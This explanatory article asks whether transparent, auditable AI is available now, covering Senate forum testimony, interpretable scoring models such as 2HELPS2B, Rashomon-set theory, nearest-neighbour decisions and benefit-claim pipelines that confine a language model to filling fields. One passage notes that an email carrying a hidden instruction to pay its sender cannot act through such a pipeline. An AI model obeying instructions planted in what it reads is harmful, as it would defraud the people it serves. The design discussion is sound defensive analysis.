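# Is transparent, auditable AI available now, or does it need research breakthroughs?

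## The claim, the reply and what the words mean

Transparent AI is a loose name for AI systems whose decisions people can follow and check. Many of the best-known systems are not transparent. A chatbot, or the software a lender uses to score applicants, makes so many calculations that even its developers often cannot explain a particular result. Some researchers and companies say that methods for making AI transparent already exist and that developers only have to use them. Others say that no method yet works for the most capable systems, and that finding one will take scientific discoveries. The disagreement depends largely on which systems each side has in mind and what it means by "transparent", which people on both sides often leave unsaid.

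### An exchange in the US Senate

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, gave a speech to launch his plan for AI legislation and called explainability "perhaps the greatest challenge we face on AI". According to the text, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he wanted anyone who asks an AI system a question to be able to learn where the answer came from and why the system gave that answer over another. He added that even experts don't always know this, and that forcing companies to reveal their algorithms would do harm. So he was asking for an account that ordinary users could understand, while companies kept the inner workings secret.

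That autumn Schumer and three other senators held a series of closed meetings with outside experts, the AI Insight Forums. The seventh, on November 29, 2023, was a three-hour session on transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). Schumer's office published the participants' written statements, including one from Michael Capps, co-founder and then chief executive of Howso, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that sells what it calls explainable AI. WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023) quoted his answer to Schumer: "Transparent, trustworthy AI is not an aspirational pipe dream—it is available today."

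In the rest of his statement, Capps made a narrower claim than that sentence does. He began with Schumer's remark about tracing the source of a sentence or an idea, which concerns generated text, and he cited ChatGPT's invented answers as evidence of the danger. But the remedy he described, called instance-based learning, is a way of making decisions. The system keeps its training data in its original form and arranges it by similarity. When a bank wants to know whether Jane Doe should get a home loan, the system looks up the ten past applicants most like her. If the bank approved all ten, the answer is yes, and those ten records are the explanation. If it approved six and refused four, the system reports that it cannot be certain and shows the records. Capps wanted regulators to insist on transparency for parole, medical intervention, college admissions and credit. He thought a black box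 like ChatGPT was probably good enough for a customer-service chatbot.

He credited "recent breakthroughs" with making an old method competitive, but he did not describe the technology as finished. He complained that it had received a tiny fraction of the money spent on its rivals, and he asked for more investment and development. By his account, "available today" means that the breakthroughs for one class of decisions have already happened. Someone could agree with this and still think that a transparent ChatGPT needs separate breakthroughs.

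Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who designs interpretable models, also sent the forum a statement, and she drew the boundary that Capps had left implicit. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, she divides machine learning into two realms, tabular data and raw data. Tabular data come in rows and columns, and each column already has a meaning, such as age, income or number of past arrests. The questions people ask of them usually have uncertain answers, such as whether someone will repay a loan or reoffend. Raw data are pixels, sound or text. A single pixel means almost nothing, but questions about raw data often have a definite answer. Rudin expects an image classifier to be right more than 99% of the time about whether a picture contains a chair.

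Rudin argued that on tabular data, a model small enough to fit on an index card predicts as well as deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. On raw data, she found complex models more justified. One plausible reason is that the people who chose a table's columns have already found many of the meaningful quantities, whereas a model that starts from pixels has to construct them. Rudin therefore proposed that high-stakes decisions based on tabular data should use a black box only if nobody can construct an equally accurate interpretable model. For images, she pointed to neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of typical birds. She offered no equivalent for generated text, but asked for laws requiring large providers of information to state its source.

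People who call the problem unsolved are mostly thinking of language models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in an essay on interpretability that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a line quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*. He and Rudin can both be right, since she is describing models small enough to fit on an index card. The disagreement is over how many important decisions such models can handle, and whether language models can be made comparably transparent.

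### Why reading the weights is not enough

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units stand in layers, and each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies every one by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice turns negative totals into zero, so that a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b puts out

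h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Designers choose how the units are arranged, and training sets the weights. In training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Nobody chooses a weight to have a particular meaning. A large language model is a network trained this way on text to predict the next or missing pieces, and it can have billions of weights. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can read all of them.

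In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why that doesn't amount to understanding. They compare a language model with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also contained many numbers, but its engineers had put each one there for a purpose. They could say what each number meant and predict, with some confidence, how changing it would affect the program's play. No one can do this for the weights of a language model.

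The same page gives an example of partial understanding. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce examined why a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The lab had already gathered statistics on which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside the model. On this question, some of the strongest activity came from positions associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the positions for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work, but noted that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to find, and that knowing what tends to activate a position is much less than knowing what it means.

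A UK House of Commons committee went further in May 2024, saying that the reasoning behind a black box's output "may be unknowable", according to the summary of its report carried by Wired-Gov. The Transluce result counts against reading that phrase to mean that none of the reasoning can be known, since it recovered a piece of it. It leaves open whether such work can ever cover a whole model.

### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

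A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that this can happen because the model is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but experts designed it by hand, and from its documentation Rudin judges that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The distinction matters for whether transparency needs research. A court or a legislature can order the disclosure that a defendant facing COMPAS needs, but such an order would not make a large neural network comprehensible.

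An interpretable model is designed so that people can follow how it reaches its output. Rudin gives a complete example that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. An algorithm selected these rules from data on defendants in Florida.

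A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces after training. Often the method fits a second, simpler model to imitate the first. Rudin objects that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. Her more serious objection is that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, included race among its variables, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this may well be a mistake, because age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race. That would not by itself make its scores fair. A faithful explanation must do more than match the model's outputs. It must also correctly predict what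 happens to the output when someone changes the factor it names. That test is hard for outsiders to run on a secret model.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is less critical of explanations given after the fact. He observes that people explain their own decisions this way, and that these explanations can still be informative even though nobody can inspect the mechanism in their brains. But he warns that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

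### Three meanings of "transparent", and one of "auditable"

In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through all of it. Lipton's test, which he calls simulatability, is whether someone with the input and the model's parameters could do every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but human patience limits its plausible meanings to a range of a few orders of magnitude, and a network with billions of weights fails under all of them. Some supposedly simple models fail too. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, fails if it has enough inputs, and Lipton thinks a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

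People also call a model transparent when each of its parts has a meaning, a property Lipton calls decomposability. The inputs must have meanings too, which rules out models that use heavily processed or anonymous variables. Even then, what a part means can depend on the other variables in the data. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy or weak immunity. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the first property, that a person can work through the model, as the stronger one, because such a model also has parts a person can explain, while a model with explainable parts may still be too big to work through.

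Schumer and Capps used a third meaning, in which an output is transparent if people can trace it to its sources. A system that compares Jane Doe with a million past borrowers is far too large for anyone to work through, but it can show the ten records behind its answer. Anyone can apply the three-rule arrest model in seconds, but nothing in it shows which defendants' records produced the rules. A developer can also take an ordinary neural network and display, next to its output, the past cases that the network represents as most similar. Lipton classes that as post-hoc explanation. It doesn't make the output traceable, because those cases don't determine the answer as the records in Capps's system do.

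(Lipton has a third category of his own, algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure: for a linear model one can prove that training settles on a single solution. It does not figure much in the public argument.)

Researchers still have not agreed on what the terms mean. *No silver bullet*, an article on formal methods for explaining models, says there is no rigorous definition of "interpretable model", and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's categories while calling the concept ill-defined. Lipton advised anyone making a claim about interpretability to define it first. "Transparent AI is available today" can be true of a system in one of these senses and false of the same system in another.

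Auditability is separate from all of them. A system is auditable if an outsider can check stated claims about it against evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition algorithms that anyone may submit, so outsiders can check how well those algorithms perform without understanding how they work. A three-rule model that a company keeps secret is easy to understand for the few people who have seen it, but nobody else can check it. Rudin's statement to the Senate includes a case where access mattered. After a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its software for analysing mixed DNA samples, a series of doubts about the software's accuracy came to light, and its use eventually ended. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar distinction between receiving information about a decision and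 being able to probe the logic behind it.

### Who gains from which answer

Howso would profit from the rules that Capps requested, since a lender barred from using a black box would have to buy or build something else. Within two months of the forum, Capps had moved from chief executive to chair of the board to spend more time on AI policy, according to WRAL TechWire's *Howso brings in new CEO, plans for opportunities in regulation* (2024). In its press release on the change, Howso reported "surging demand" for its product and named Mastercard among its customers. Capps told the Senate that the latest version of the software is open source, so outsiders can test at least some of his claims about it. Rudin has an academic's stake, a research programme that public agencies and foundations have funded. She has also criticised vendors on her own side, writing that some companies' claims for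 their proprietary interpretable software are "not impressive".

Sellers of opaque systems have more money at risk. Rudin reports that the three free rules and COMPAS had similar error rates on the Florida data, and she sees no clear way for a company to charge for the rules. She adds that firms that profit from a secret score aren't necessarily responsible for its individual mistakes. The study *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* argues that existing investment in black boxes and the difficulty of building good interpretable models also encourage companies to market post-hoc explanations as a substitute.

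These sellers can gain from either answer to the question of availability. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and it later repeated this to the UK Parliament. It used the claim to answer people who wanted safety guidelines. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are campaigners and not neutral reporters, recount that Neel Nanda called the statement plainly false and that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, conceded under pressure that it was untrue. Nanda heads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, which means finding out from a network's internals how it computes. The essay *When the black box problem becomes the default message* makes the opposite accusation, that companies benefit from vague talk of an impenetrable black box because it blurs the difference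 between what nobody can know and what they could find out with enough money and attention.

The claim that transparent, auditable AI is available now takes three forms. For decisions made from records, such as loans, bail and medical risk, supporters say that interpretable models already exist and predict as well as black boxes. For work that needs language, some say that engineers can combine an opaque language model with other parts that people can check. Others say that developers can already train a language model to be interpretable from the start, so that people can trace its outputs through concepts they can name. The opposing claim is that nobody yet knows how to make frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, transparent enough to check, and that doing so will take new discoveries.

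## Available now for decisions made from records

Under Rudin's rule, a high-stakes decision based on tabular data may use a black box only if nobody can build an interpretable model that predicts as well. Whoever wants to use the black box has to prove this. In her statement to the Senate forum, Rudin asked regulators to apply the rule to at least bail, parole, home loans and many medical decisions. She would allow exceptions for a model that is right 100% of the time and for results that people can easily check. If she is right that interpretable models match black boxes on such data, a court or a lender could follow the rule today without losing accuracy.

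Rudin had already suggested this mandate in her 2018 paper, along with a weaker one that would require an organisation introducing a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. The weaker version doesn't require anyone to prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, which is difficult because people can only try to build one and fail. Rudin conceded that the stronger mandate, if applied too broadly, could drive companies away from areas where machine learning might do some good. But after working on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

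### Three kinds of model that people can read

All three start from a table in which each row is a past case, and one column records what happened. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case, and each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. The three-rule arrest model is a close relative called a rule list. A sparse tree is one with few leaves, and a program can find one by searching for the tree f that minimises

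(share of past cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves in f).

The number λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the past cases, or ten cases in a table of a thousand.

A scoring system gives points for each fact about a person and converts the total into a risk. People have written these by hand for about a century. Rudin's earliest example is a parole scale from 1928 that gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. An algorithm called RiskSLIM now chooses the points from data. It gives each input j a whole number bⱼ between −10 and 10, and looks for the combination that minimises

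(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points).

Here n is the number of past cases, xᵢⱼ is the value of input j for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened to that person and −1 if it didn't. The first part is small when totals are high for people who had the event and low for those who didn't, and it grows fastest for confident mistakes. The second part again penalizes size.

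The third kind, a generalised additive model, replaces the points with curves. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, and inputs x₁ to xₖ, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

The designer can print each f as a curve, so a reader looks up one height per input and adds the heights. In an ordinary linear model, each extra year of age has to change the score by the same amount. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says she knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model where that is appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off, which a curve can represent.

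A purely additive model can't represent combinations, such as two drugs that are dangerous only when someone takes them together. A designer can add a term for a chosen pair of inputs, but each term adds another chart to read. How often combinations matter has to be tested. Rudin quotes Bruce Hoadley, a designer of credit scores at Fair Isaac, who reported around 2001 that he had tried hard to add adjustments for combinations, but none improved his scorecard's results on new cases. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

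### Why older methods did worse

Many people have a low opinion of simple models because the programs that built them didn't search very well. The best-known decision-tree program, CART, dates from 1984 and is greedy. It picks the single question that best separates the outcomes, splits the cases, repeats this within each group, and then prunes branches that don't help. It never goes back to check whether a different first question would have led to a better tree.

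As an invented example of how this goes wrong, suppose that borrowers default when they are self-employed or have a long loan, but not when both are true, and that all four combinations are equally common. Half of the borrowers then default whether or not they are self-employed, and whether their loans are long or short. Neither fact alone improves the predictions, so a greedy program has no basis for choosing either, though a tree that uses both makes no mistakes. Real data are rarely this neat, but Rudin says that greedy methods can end up with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

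Newer programs optimise the whole model at once. They can't check every possible model. With 24 candidate inputs, of which at most six may carry points, RiskSLIM's range of −10 to 10 allows about nine trillion scoring systems. The programs instead use proofs to rule out huge numbers of candidates without examining them. For example, if the first two rules of a list guarantee a worse score than the best complete list found so far, the program can skip every list that starts with those rules. CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule arrest model, combines theorems of this kind with fast data structures, and found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. The older shortcut for scoring systems was to fit an ordinary statistical model and round its weights, which Rudin says tends to give inaccurate models.

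The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped create the decision-tree algorithm CART, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was grading the trees CART produced, and that CART may have missed better ones. Programs can now find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and can sometimes list every good one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) is an attempt to make that listing efficient.

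Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take a lot of computation and specialist knowledge, that a black box is much less trouble when the data are clean, and that many organisations employ nobody with the right training. Several of the methods are available now for anyone to download, but a county court may have no one who can use them.

### A seizure score, worked through

Rudin's main example for the Senate was 2HELPS2B, a scoring system that she developed with neurologists. Critically ill patients can have seizures with no outward sign, which doctors can detect only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording costs a lot in staff and equipment, so hospitals need to know whom to keep monitoring. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in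 Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to choose these points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be small seizures | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or rhythmic slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating or rhythmic pattern faster than two cycles per second (one widespread slow-wave pattern doesn't count) | 1 |
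| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 |

Take an imaginary patient with a history of epilepsy. Her EEG shows isolated spikes, and repeating discharges over the left side of the brain at 1.5 cycles per second, with no extra activity on top and no brief bursts. She has one point for her history, one for the spikes and one for the discharges, which makes three. A total of three means a 50% risk of a seizure during monitoring. If the discharges speed up to 2.5 cycles per second she gains a fourth point, and the risk goes up to 73%. The published risks all fit one formula,

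risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)),

so the points table and this line are the entire model. Nobody needs a separate explanation of the result, and anyone can work out what a different finding would have done to it.

The score also remained accurate for patients its designers had never seen. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) applied it to 2,111 patients at six centres and compared the predicted risks with how many had seizures.

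| Total | Predicted risk | Had seizures, original data | Had seizures, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

They also found that the first hour of recording was enough to calculate a useful score. They recommended stopping after that hour for patients with no points, recording for at least 12 hours for those with one point, and recording for at least 24 hours for those with two or more. The study left out patients monitored after cardiac arrest, so its results don't show whether the score works for them.

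Rudin told the Senate that 2HELPS2B is as accurate as any black box anyone could build from these data, including deep neural networks. The 2017 paper supports a narrower claim, because Struck and colleagues compared the score only with versions of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. They measured accuracy partly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen recording with a seizure gets a higher score than one without, with ties counting half. The score's AUC was 0.819. A logistic regression with fractional weights and no limit on inputs used 21 of them and reached 0.837, and its predicted risks were also slightly closer to the truth. The margins of error overlap, and a doctor could reasonably prefer to add up six whole numbers at the bedside. But Rudin's rule sets no tolerance, so a regulator applying it would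 have to decide whether 0.819 and 0.837 count as "equally accurate".

The score also depends on human skill. A trained reader looks at the EEG trace and decides whether it contains features such as repeating discharges on one side. The people who entered the original data first had to pass an examination in the terminology for these features. The inputs are tabular because experts have already turned a raw signal into a few yes-or-no answers. A hospital that wanted software to read the trace as well would face the harder kind of problem that Rudin sets apart. A readable score also does not automatically suit new purposes. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether the score can predict recovery and death in intensive care, and cautions that measures of this sort need careful validation for such a use.

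### Why there might be a simple model to find

One good score for seizures doesn't show that parole boards and banks can have one too, but Rudin gives a general reason to expect it. Her argument starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that for many datasets, a large number of quite different models predict about equally well.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set formally. Let F be all the models under consideration, such as every decision tree up to a certain depth. Let L̂(f) be the share of past cases that model f gets wrong, and let f̂ be the model with the lowest share. For a chosen tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

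R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

If the best tree is wrong on 30% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the number of models in this set divided by the number in F.

A large Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one, probably has simple members. For example, if a complicated wavy curve predicts well and so does every curve in a wide band around it, a smoother curve is likely to fit within that band. This only works if simple functions can get close to the complicated ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) therefore treats a large Rashomon set as a guarantee that simpler accurate models exist "under suitable assumptions".

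The 2023 paper argues that the set should be large because of noise. Noise here means that chance affects the outcome, so two people with identical records can turn out differently. The argument has four steps.

1. Noise makes a model's measured error less stable. Take a model that is wrong on 10% of cases, and let chance flip 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong on 26% of them (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). The variance of a yes-or-no error with rate r is r(1 − r), so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

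2. Higher variance allows a wider gap between how well a model does on past cases and how well it will do on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every truly good model is at most

   (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ)),

   where n is the number of past cases, |R| is the number of truly good models, and σ² is the largest variance among them.

3. An analyst who tests models on cases held back from training notices the gap and switches to simpler models. Semenova and colleagues imitated this with CART on four datasets. As they added noise, the tree depth that did best on held-back cases became smaller.

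4. Among simpler models, a larger fraction are good. Making trees deeper adds good trees, but it adds bad ones much faster. The team calculated this for 19 datasets, and the ratio fell as the trees or linear models became more complex.

The analyst now has a class of fairly simple models, many of them good, and by the neighbourhood argument even simpler ones may do about as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rough check that requires none of this mathematics. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the data, the Rashomon set is probably large. A regulator could use this as a quick first test of whether a vendor's black box is necessary.

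### Where the argument stops

This argument proves less than Rudin's statement to the Senate suggests. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is "mostly supported by experiments". Their main results are for yes-or-no outcomes, with every mistake counted equally. The third step depends on a competent analyst. In the mathematics, "simple" means a shallower tree or fewer inputs, which may not be simple enough for a judge, since a tree seven questions deep can have 128 leaves.

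The case for simple models also weakens as the number of records, n, grows, because both terms in the second step's formula shrink. A hospital with five thousand recordings has good reason to keep its model small. A card company with hundreds of millions of transactions might have enough data to find real, complicated patterns, even though individual outcomes remain uncertain.

Rudin makes clear that the argument gives little support where outcomes are not noisy. When the input determines the answer, as in her example of the chair, a good enough model can be right nearly every time, and far fewer other models may be nearly as good. She puts computer vision and language in this category and says that enormously complex networks dominate them. Her reasoning about loans and bail therefore doesn't support the case for a transparent chatbot.

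Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about individuals, which is a drawback of the Rashomon effect even for loans and bail. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the predictions in a Rashomon set can differ. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a best model that is wrong on 2% of cases, two differing sets of predictions can disagree on at most about 8% of people on average. If the best model is wrong on 30%, the limit is about 45%. Actual disagreement may be much lower, but it tends to rise with noise. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this disagreement in predictions of reoffending. A defendant who can read the three rules that count against him can still ask why the court didn't use an equally accurate list that would have let him go home.

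*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) shows that if someone alters K of the n records in a dataset, every model in the old Rashomon set (the pool of good models) also belongs to the new one, provided the tolerance rises by an amount proportional to K/n. An auditor who reruns the work on slightly different data should therefore find much the same pool, though someone still has to choose which model to use.

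By 2026 Rudin wanted users to make that choice. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report from the professional society for operations research, describes her keynote at its analytics conference that year. She repeated that noise leads to simple models, and said that earlier researchers had mistaken the limits of their algorithms for the limits of simple models. She also criticized the practice of returning only one model. She argued that a program should return all the models that are good enough, and that people should then filter them for fairness or for common-sense requirements, such as risk never falling as debt rises. Her group already does this for decision trees through an interactive display. The idea is attractive, but a lender could pick whichever accurate model approves its most profitable customers. A rule that relied on this approach would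 have to make lenders record which model they chose and why.

### Deciding from the ten most similar cases

Capps's version of the claim relies on instance-based learning, which uses no rules, points or curves. The system measures how far Jane Doe's record is from every past applicant's, finds the ten most similar applicants, and uses the bank's decisions on those ten to decide her application.

Everything depends on the word "nearest". A common way to measure the distance between two people a and b with k recorded facts is

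d(a, b) = √(w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)²),

where the weights w set how much each fact counts. Suppose Jane is 40 and earns $50,000, and the bank has two past applicants, one aged 41 who earned $56,000 and one aged 60 who earned $51,000. With equal weights and income in dollars, the distances are about 6,000 and 1,000, so the 60-year-old is the better match. With income in thousands of dollars, they are about 6 and 20, and now the 41-year-old is. If the bank approved one of them and refused the other, Jane's result could depend on the unit of measurement.

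Designers usually rescale the columns so that each varies by a similar amount. This is itself a choice to make a typical difference in age count as much as a typical difference in income. Alternatively, a program can learn the weights that best predict past decisions. Those weights are a trained model, and Jane needs to see them along with the ten records to know why the system chose those ten.

With four or five inputs, Jane could probably work it out by looking at the records. With as many inputs as COMPAS uses, ten records contain more than 1,300 entries, and each neighbour will resemble her in some ways and differ in others. Similarity also becomes less informative as inputs are added. If the inputs are unrelated and evenly spread, the squared distance between two random people typically varies by about 84% of its average with two inputs, but by only about 12% with a hundred. Almost everyone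 is then about equally far from Jane, so small changes to the weights can change which ten people are nearest. The effect is weaker in real data, where inputs overlap in what they measure.

One alternative is to compare only near-identical cases. Rudin favours this for estimating cause and effect, partly because people can inspect the matched groups. But twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations, so most people will have few exact matches, and someone has to decide which facts may differ.

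The ten records in the loan example show whom the bank approved, so a system that follows them will repeat the bank's past judgement, including any prejudice in it. Predicting who will repay would require repayment records, which exist only for people who got a loan.

Still, an auditor of an instance-based learning system can recompute any decision exactly from the stored cases, the weights and the number of neighbours. She can also delete one of Jane's ten records, replace it with the next nearest, and see immediately whether the decision changes. With an ordinary neural network, she would generally have to retrain the model without that record to find out.

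## Available now by combining language models with parts that can be checked

An interpretable model for loans or bail takes a table as its input. Many offices work from letters, emails and phone calls, and nothing else handles free text as well as a large neural network. The second version of the claim is that engineers can restrict the network to small jobs, such as turning a letter into a row of a table, leave the decision to ordinary code, written rules and databases, and log every step. The language model is still a black box, but supporters say that outsiders can check the system as a whole because the model no longer makes any decisions.

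Whether that is true depends on how much judgement the small jobs involve, which is easiest to see in an example.

### A benefit claim, from email to payment

Imagine a welfare benefit that pays $150 a week, plus $60 for each dependent child, minus 55 cents for every dollar the household earns above $100. Nobody with more than $16,000 in savings qualifies. With c children and weekly household earnings of e dollars, the award is

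150 + 60c − 0.55 × max(0, e − 100),

or nothing if the result is negative. A claimant, Maria, writes that her husband moved out in March. He still stays most weekends to see their two children, and he pays half the rent. She works 18 hours a week in a bakery for $12 an hour, and has about $4,000 saved.

| Step | What happens | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Storing | The system saves the email as it arrived. | That nobody has altered it |
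| 2. Reading | A language model fills in four fields: two children, earnings of $216 a week, savings of $4,000, no partner at home. Beside each entry it copies a supporting passage from the email. | The entries and the passages, but not how the model got from one to the other |
| 3. Checking | Ordinary code rejects impossible entries, confirms that the passages appear in the email, and compares the earnings with payroll records. | Everything, by running the code again |
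| 4. Deciding | A rules engine, which is a program that applies written rules to named facts, works out 150 + 120 − 0.55 × 116 = $206.20 a week. | Everything, by hand if necessary |
| 5. Logging | The system records the entries, the versions of the model and the rules, each rule that applied, and the result. Code puts the result into a standard letter. | Everything, if the log is complete |

Four of the five steps can be inspected, but the whole award depends on the other one. A husband who stays most weekends and pays half the rent might count as living there. If the model had entered "yes" for a partner, the code would have added his wages to Maria's. If he earned $500 a week, the household's earnings would have been $716, the deduction would have been $338.80, and Maria would have received nothing. Either entry would pass every later check and leave an equally tidy log.

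The copied passage is a post-hoc explanation, so it doesn't establish why the model made its entry. The model could have copied the sentence about weekends and entered "yes". An auditor can delete that sentence and run the model again to see whether the entry changes, but this tests only one email. She could also measure how often the model gets the field wrong. If caseworkers reread 1,000 emails and disagree with the model on 30, its error rate is about 3%, give or take one percentage point. However, the caseworkers may not agree with each other about what counts as living with a partner.

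A cautious office would ask Maria to confirm the entry before deciding. That question could have been on a printed form, so the model would only be saving her some effort, though that may matter a lot to people who struggle with forms. With the seizure score 2HELPS2B, a trained person does the equivalent reading, and hospitals can question that person.

Even without Maria's confirmation, the design limits how much harm a bad reading can do. The model can only fill in four fields, so if an email contains a hidden instruction to pay the sender $10,000, there is no field for it. The code can also reject a claim for 40 children. Faults in the rules are easy to trace because the version history shows who changed 55 cents to 65, and when. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, makes the same point about Facebook. If its recommendations ran on handwritten code and an employee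 added a line to demote an ethnic minority, a court could find the line and who wrote it, but a trained network contains no such line.

### Taking the network out of the finished system

Some researchers would like to go further and deploy no large network at all. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024), from the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety centre, proposes that language models should write AI systems as plain code. To correct a mistake, a language model would write a readable change to the code, whereas ordinary training would adjust the network's weights. The change would be submitted as a pull request, the usual way for programmers to suggest changes to shared code. Other people would read it, automatic tests would run, and someone would accept or reject it.

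Segerie and Gédéon describe a program that scores job applications and starts marking down signs that the applicant is a woman. If the program were plain code, a reviewer could find the part responsible and remove it without retraining anything. The version history would show which change introduced the bias and why. Segerie and Gédéon would accept some small neural networks at first, each trained on a narrow task. They want many specialised programs rather than one general one, so a household robot would have separate functions for washing the dishes and walking the dog.

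Their best evidence is Stockfish, a chess program that contained no deep learning before 2020. Between versions 1.0 and 10, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 on the Elo scale, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. The Elo formula gives the weaker of two players an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(difference / 400)),

so with a difference of 780 points, the old version would expect to take about 1% of the points in a match against the new one. People had improved a program enormously, one reviewed change at a time, without making it much longer. But chess is unusually suitable for this. Its rules are exact, and developers can test a change by having the program play thousands of games against its previous version. The developers also added a neural network for judging positions in 2020, because it made the program stronger.

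Segerie and Gédéon also cite Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. Eureka's formulas were short and outperformed those written by human experts. The readable formula only guides the training, and the resulting controller is still a neural network. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that their proposal is more demanding, since they want explicit code for the whole agent.

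They call their argument "armchair reasoning" and say the plan may not be possible yet. It also needs a very capable language model to write the code, and they see no way to build one except by deep learning. They would therefore confine that model to a laboratory and release only the code that passes an audit. This would require an international agreement to confine all powerful models, and they admit the world is not moving toward one. Constructability is therefore a forecast about what coding models will make possible, and only small programs can be built this way now. People already do something similar when they ask a language model to write a short text-matching rule and use it in place of a trained classifier.

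### Keeping the network as one component

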